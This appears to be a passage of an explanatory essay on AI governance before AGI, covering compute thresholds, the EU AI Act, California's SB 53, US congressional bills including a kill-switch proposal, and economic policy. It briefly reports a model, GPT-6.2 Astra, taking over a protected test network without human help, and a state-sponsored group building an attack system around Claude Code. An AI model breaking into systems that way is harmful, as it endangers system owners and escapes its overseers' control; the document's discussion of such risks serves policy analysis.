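Opposition can limit a crisis or make it worse. If protests led to a law requiring hospitals to keep manual backups, failures would spread less easily. But Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", who depend on the AI industry for their living, and "anti-AI radicals", whom the industry has impoverished. Violence between them would be a further shock to the same institutions. In the earlier example, opposition could push the number of further failures below one or above it.

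Jedlička's own proposal deals more directly with upheaval before AGI. A "technological singularity" is a supposed threshold in AI development, such as the arrival of AGI or of AI that rapidly improves itself, after which life changes profoundly. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that happens because people expect that threshold to arrive. They begin to act as if AGI were inevitable or already arriving, and their reaction becomes powerful enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it.

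If most voters and generals became convinced that one country would have AGI within a year, the voters might elect a government that closed the data centres, or a rival country might threaten to bomb them. Either event could cause a severe political crisis before AGI existed, even if the prediction was wrong. In Robert Merton's story of the bank run, the rumour came true because people believed it, whereas fear of AGI could delay or prevent its arrival. Jedlička also allows for the possibility that people ignore the warnings and AGI arrives anyway.

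The idea of a social singularity helps explain how upheaval could come before AGI, because people's beliefs about AI would cause it, rather than AI's capabilities. It is much less useful as a forecast. Jedlička says that protest, backlash and regulatory delay are not enough to count as a social singularity. By that standard, one had not happened by December 2026. Many Americans had voted against data centres and students had changed their plans, but neither reaction had stopped companies from building more capable systems.

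Jedlička does not say when such a break would occur, and accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for years before a sudden revolt interrupted it. He also warns against relying too much on societies' record of adapting to earlier technologies, because the societies still here to study are the ones that adapted, and none of them had to deal with machines more intelligent than people.

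## Should guardrails bind before AGI arrives?

Societies adapted to earlier technologies partly by making rules for them, often after years of accidents. Commercial steamboats had been running in America for 45 years, and their boiler explosions had killed more than 2,000 people, by the time Congress created a serious inspection system in 1852. Some researchers and politicians expect to have much less time with AI. They want guardrails (rules, technical limits or institutions that prevent or contain harm) to take effect before AGI arrives. They think a rule that applies only once a system counts as AGI will come too late.

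### Why AGI makes a poor trigger

Courts need to know when a legal duty begins, and AGI has no agreed definition. Sam Altman has called it "not a super useful term", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). If duties began only once AGI existed, a developer could postpone them by insisting on a demanding definition, such as the one in OpenAI's charter.

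Governments might also recognise AGI late. Under Shane Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI, teams would spend months searching a system for weak points after it had passed all the typical tasks. Millions of people could be using the system before that search ended.

Institutions take even longer to build. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's rules on AI in hiring, credit and policing will not apply until December 2027. If AGI arrives within three years, as Demis Hassabis expects, a law that takes this long would have to be well under way already to apply in time.

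The Federation of American Scientists brought about 80 people from government, universities and industry to the US Capitol in September 2025 to discuss these problems. They disagreed about when AGI would come, but broadly agreed that the uncertainty was a reason to plan early. They suggested watching for particular abilities in AI systems, such as automating much of research and development or working alone for long periods. They also favoured "no-regrets" steps that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as giving the government its own experts to test AI. The meeting was not a neutral sample of opinion, because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, co-organised and funded it.

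These are good reasons not to use AGI as a trigger. They don't settle which earlier trigger would work better.

### Closing the "gates"

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes one of the strictest answers. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A Go program is intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that needs constant supervision is general but not autonomous. Aguirre would let developers build very capable systems of these limited kinds, which he calls "Tool AI", but would prohibit systems that combine all three properties at human level or above.

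He proposes four measures:

- Developers would measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI.
- Governments would cap that computation by law and through security features in the chips.
- Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so a victim would have to show only that the system caused the harm, not that the developer was careless. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection from this liability.
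- The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and control before anyone built or released them.

Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, which makes enforcement more realistic. In the long run, though, Aguirre's plan needs international agreements, because a cap in one country would do little if a rival country ignored it.

The gates are designed to prevent dangers that require a general agent, such as loss of control. They would not have prevented the flash crash, the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal or Robodebt. Aguirre accepts that Tool AI would still be highly disruptive, but thinks people can govern those risks as they govern those of other powerful technologies.

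The three properties also come in degrees, so using them only partly avoids the problem of defining AGI. GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model that took over a well-protected test network without human help. Whether it already has all three properties depends on how much autonomy and intelligence count as "high". A cap on computation avoids that argument, but it replaces the three properties with a number.

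### Counting computation

Laws in Europe and California already set thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training a large language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 400 billion adjustable values and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold of 10^25 but below California's of 10^26.

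| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" | Above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers |
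| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties began in August 2025, and enforcement powers in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, explains that the European Commission can now demand documents, access models for testing and order developers to reduce risks. Developers have until August 2027 to bring into compliance any models that were on the market before August 2025, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

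Measuring a model by the computation used to train it has large practical advantages, because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts and an official can check it without deciding what intelligence is. But the figure doesn't measure what people can do with the model.

That gap is growing. In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) examine improvements that don't come from the underlying model, such as letting it work longer on each problem, connecting it to tools or giving it specialised data. With one such method, a model with only four billion adjustable values performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Goemans and colleagues also cite research in which specialised data improved performance by as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation would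 have. If the same were true of a dangerous skill, a model trained with 10^23 operations could match one at California's threshold while facing none of the duties.

The European law can adapt to this better than a fixed threshold could. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based partly on how many businesses use it.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

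AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do in tests. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as cyber attack needs adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical", it also needs them during development. GPT-6.2 Astra's "Critical" cyber rating is a working example of a guardrail that applies before AGI, because it depends only on one dangerous ability.

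The framework's weakness is that OpenAI writes the thresholds, does much of the testing and can revise the framework itself. Representative Sara Jacobs criticises the whole industry for this in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that companies write their own rules while their models break into other companies' systems.

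California's SB 53 is a compromise between relying on companies' judgement and replacing it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence so that officials can check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach suits a period when governments know less about the models than their developers do, but it depends on the state having enough experts to verify what companies report. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to get better at evaluating models.

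Even a careful developer can miss what a model will be able to do after release. Goemans and colleagues cite as an example a complex system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built in autumn 2025 around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They recommend that developers ask what people with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, since nobody can find the model's absolute limit.

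The American government has been checking models though no law requires it. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review before release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration gave the model "the green light for a broad launch", in the words of an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), senators argued that a rigorous and predictable process needs a statute. An informal arrangement can start quickly, but companies can't be sure what will satisfy officials, and a later administration can drop the arrangement.

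Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The list could stop development before anyone agreed that AGI existed. But the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A list broad enough to catch a dangerous system early may well also cover useful systems people already rely on.

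### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main American proposals for regulating the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and Congress had not passed any of them by early December.

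| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Conditions for release | Models must meet government safety standards | Every advanced model needs approval | No binding federal safety standards |
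| Most unusual feature | Limits on how fast abilities grow | A full licensing system | The lightest requirements of the three |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the view that rules should apply before AGI arrives. It would let the regulator require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in developing them. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research, which might otherwise bring AGI sooner. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, an idea close to Aguirre's.

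Most of the law's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, so a law meant to take effect before AGI might take effect after it. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models in cyber attack by only a few months, so they might match the best closed models of June 2027 long before the rules began.

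The delay is partly justified, because a new regulator would have to recruit specialists and write standards that survive a legal challenge. The draft partly makes up for the delay by giving the Commerce Secretary power to halt dangerous models almost immediately. That power is useful against an obvious danger, but until the government has its own evaluators, the Secretary would depend heavily on companies and outside researchers to identify dangers. In the meantime, the White House's SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

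The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how such emergency powers could work under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary could restrict a model provisionally for 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

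A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, addresses whether anyone could carry out such an order. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Act could do little about open-weight models, because developers don't control downloaded copies.

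### Harms that depend on use

The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. SB 53 has a very similar definition. Such laws could cover a cyber attack on a power grid, but not a million people failing to find work, because that involves no property damage and no single incident. They also leave out most accumulative risk.

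Capability thresholds are particularly ill-suited to limiting job losses because they would exempt the weak systems behind so-so automation, which replaces workers but raises productivity little. Even for strong systems, the number of jobs lost depends on prices, how many firms adopt AI and how quickly new tasks appear, none of which a developer can measure before release.

Persuasion is almost as hard to regulate through limits on training computation, because post-training affects a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. A test of persuasive ability would be a better trigger for regulation, but it would still miss a swarm of fake accounts, since each message could be harmless by itself.

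Goemans and colleagues describe a similar problem that arises when many AI systems interact. If one model becomes dominant, a subtle flaw in it could appear everywhere at once, and AI agents in financial markets could set off a chain of failures. Testing one copy of a model would not reveal either danger. They therefore suggest adding rules for the organisations that supply AI, the products built on models, the cloud services that run them and the way agents interact. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in sharing responsibility, but they don't propose dropping the duties on developers.

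Rules about use are often better suited to these harms. After the flash crash, regulators required trading to stop when prices moved too far, which works whether the cause is a simple rule, an advanced model or a frightened person. A benefits office could likewise refuse to collect a debt until an official had checked the evidence, which would have helped in both the Netherlands and Australia.

The AI Act includes rules of this kind, but the EU has postponed many of them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments delaying them are now in force. According to the National Law Review, rules for AI in employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices were postponed until August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates. For now,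 the EU can therefore enforce rules on the largest models, but not most of its rules on the decisions AI makes about people's lives.

Some transparency rules that apply to systems far below AGI took effect in August 2026. They require certain companies to tell people when they are talking to AI and to disclose deepfakes. In earlier research, however, many viewers failed to notice the labels on AI-made political advertisements.

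### What economists want done now

In July 2026 the four-sentence statement *We Must Act Now* called for preparation before AI transforms the economy. Four researchers, including Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, organised it, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it at first, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

The signatories think AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time. They mention large-scale job displacement as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. They want leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

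The economists' statement does not mention AGI, so nobody has to agree on a definition before acting. But it contains no policy, budget or deadline, and it doesn't explain how a government would know whether AI was complementing people. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* attributes the broad agreement to this vagueness. Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen both signed, although they would probably disagree about almost any detailed programme. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too. The statement is good evidence that economists take the possibility seriously, but it offers little help in choosing a policy.

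The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine's development, and thought that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu replied that companies are already steering AI, because their pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

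Cochrane's example supports part of his case, because no official in 1780 could have designed a sensible policy for railways. But the boiler inspections of 1852 dealt with a known danger in one use of steam, and did not require anyone to predict its future. Passengers would have been safer if Congress had acted sooner. Governments can likewise prepare for job losses without deciding which AI systems companies should build.

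Taxes are one place to start. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo calculated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of at least 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. Suppose an employee costs a firm $100 a day, $20 of which is tax, and an AI system could do the work for $95. The firm saves $5 by replacing the employee, even though the employee would cost only $80 without the tax. Taxing labour and software more equally would discourage such so-so automation and leave firms free to adopt AI that really was much cheaper. But lower taxes on pay would leave a gap in public finances unless the government raised other taxes.

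Wage insurance would help people who have to take a lower-paid job. An American programme for workers displaced by trade paid some people aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $48,000 a year to $38,000 would receive the full $10,000. The programme, which stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, required workers to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. A version for AI should probably not depend on the cause, since economists with millions of payroll records still can't agree on which losses AI has caused.

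Gene Sperling, who led the White House's National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues for full employment. Policymakers can pursue this goal without having to establish that AI caused job losses. If a stronger economy raised the share of unemployed people who find work each month from 25% to 30%, job losses could rise by a fifth without increasing unemployment. Full employment helps less if people lack the skills for the available jobs. Young Americans have already lost ground in occupations exposed to AI while national unemployment was around 4%.

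Other proposals are broader. Anthropic describes nine categories of ideas, covering areas such as training, taxes, social services and faster permits for construction, but says it doesn't know which policies will prove best. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) lists social and political stability among eight challenges, alongside inequality and education.

### Triggers based on harm

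Economic help can begin automatically when people start to suffer, however capable AI is by then. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households when the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. Congress would agree on the payments in advance, so they would not be delayed by debate during a crisis.

This trigger would respond well to a sudden fall in hiring. If the share of unemployed people finding work each month dropped from 25% to 15%, as in the earlier example, the average would cross Sahm's line in the third month. But if AI caused the same number of layoffs gradually over ten years, unemployment might rise too slowly to set off payments. The trigger would also miss heavy job losses among young people in a few occupations. A government could add triggers for particular regions or age groups,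 but figures for small groups are less reliable and would cause more false alarms.

A harm-based trigger is unsuitable when the first harm could be enormous or irreversible. Paying people soon after they lose their income can prevent most of the damage, but payments can't undo an attack with an engineered disease. Capability thresholds make more sense for risks like that because they apply before anyone gets hurt.

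### Resilience as an alternative

Societies can build resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, without first defining AGI. Hospitals can keep paper procedures and practise using them. Banks can agree on how to make payments if a shared AI service fails, and election officials can keep paper ballots so that a court can check a disputed count. These preparations would also help in a storm or an ordinary computer failure, so they are worth making even if AI never causes a serious disruption.

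In the earlier example of ten organisations that fail in the same week, even slightly better backups could turn a growing crisis into one that fades.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to rules that depend on predicting AI's abilities. However, organisations tend to invest too little in backups, because much of the benefit goes to others that rely on their services. Making these organisations resilient may require regulation, which can take as long to introduce as AI regulation.

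Goemans and colleagues treat resilience as an addition to rules for models and their suppliers. This seems right for cyber attacks. Safeguards on new models can delay attackers for some months, but the delay achieves little unless organisations use it to repair their systems.

### Wrong targets and powerful companies

The history of the AI Act supports the objection that early rules may address the wrong thing. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI mainly by its intended use and contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add a set of rules for these models. They could add them to the Act because it was still a draft, but a finished law might have stayed out of date for years.

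Some proposals would let regulators loosen a rule but not tighten it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed officials to raise its threshold of 10^26 operations, which would exempt developers as large models became common. It had no provision for lowering the threshold, although better tools and methods can make smaller models more dangerous. A threshold that regulators could move either way, with a public explanation, would handle both problems better.

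Early rules may also entrench large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new competitors. To avoid this, the FRONTIER Act reserved its audits for developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. If an annual audit cost $5 million, it would add about 1.5% to the costs of a developer at that threshold, but it could ruin a company with only $10 million to spend. Licensing every advanced model, as the MONITOR Act would, carries a greater risk of delay, and a newcomer can't earn money from a model while waiting for approval.

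Large companies can gain from weak rules as well as from strict ones. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger regulation later. Legislators who had just passed one AI law might be reluctant to spend time on another. Setting a review date for the law and letting states adopt stricter rules would reduce this danger better than waiting for AGI.

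Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that inaction has the worse record. He points to social media, where he says Congress let companies regulate themselves and failed to protect the public.

### Does one danger distract from the other?

Some critics think talk of AGI distracts from the people AI already harms. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument in response to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They wanted regulators to focus on exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power. People who fear human extinction sometimes make the opposite complaint, that arguments about deepfakes and biased software take political attention away from a much greater danger.

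Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms, in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained greater. This is good evidence about the public, but it may not hold for legislators, who have limited time and votes to divide between the two issues.

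The aims of preventing present and future AI failures overlap in some legal rules and compete in others. Incident reporting and independent testing help with both. A right to appeal against an automated decision can help a parent wrongly accused of fraud, but it can't control a superintelligent system. A cap on training computation is aimed at future systems and wouldn't help that parent. Europe decided to delay its rules on high-risk uses but keep those for large models. This isn't clear evidence that future risks distracted lawmakers from present harms, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the delayed rules were also late.

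### The cost of acting too early or too late

Governments deciding whether to regulate AI before AGI arrives face what Singer and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act before they understand AI, they may end up stuck with useless rules, but waiting for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The right choice depends on the burden a rule imposes as well as the size of the danger.

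Suppose a rule costs C a year and would prevent a share e of a loss L, which has a chance p of happening each year without the rule. The rule is worth having when p × e × L is greater than C, so the break-even chance is C/(e × L). The figures below are invented to show how much the answer can vary.

| Rule | Cost per year | Possible loss | Share prevented | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
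| Incident reports and independent tests | $1 billion | $500 billion | 10% | 2% |
| A halt to more capable models | $200 billion | $500 billion | 50% | 80% |
| The same halt, with a far greater danger | $200 billion | $100 trillion | 50% | 0.4% |

Reporting and testing are worth their cost even if a crisis is unlikely and they prevent only a small part of it. A halt that sacrificed large economic benefits would be very hard to justify if the worst outcome it could prevent were a severe financial crisis, but easy to justify if there were a 1% yearly chance of losing something worth a whole year of world output. The case for Aguirre's caps, unlike the case for reporting, testing and backups, therefore depends on the claim that systems near AGI could do that much damage. The evidence from jobs and elections so far offers little support for this claim.

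This calculation assumes that a mistaken rule and a missed danger are equally easy to correct, which is often untrue. Korinek argues that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", because societies may have only a few years to adapt to AI, whereas they had decades to adapt to steam and electricity. But delaying a useful medical system could cause deaths that nobody would count, and a permanent licensing office might keep its powers long after they stopped being useful. Emergency orders that expire after 90 days, and laws that lapse unless Congress renews them, limit the harm from acting too early.

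Delaying guardrails is riskier for an open-weight model than for one that runs only on its developer's computers. A government can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a developer can add safeguards to a model it hosts or shut it down if something goes wrong. Officials therefore have more reason to test open-weight models before release than to demand early approval for hosted ones.
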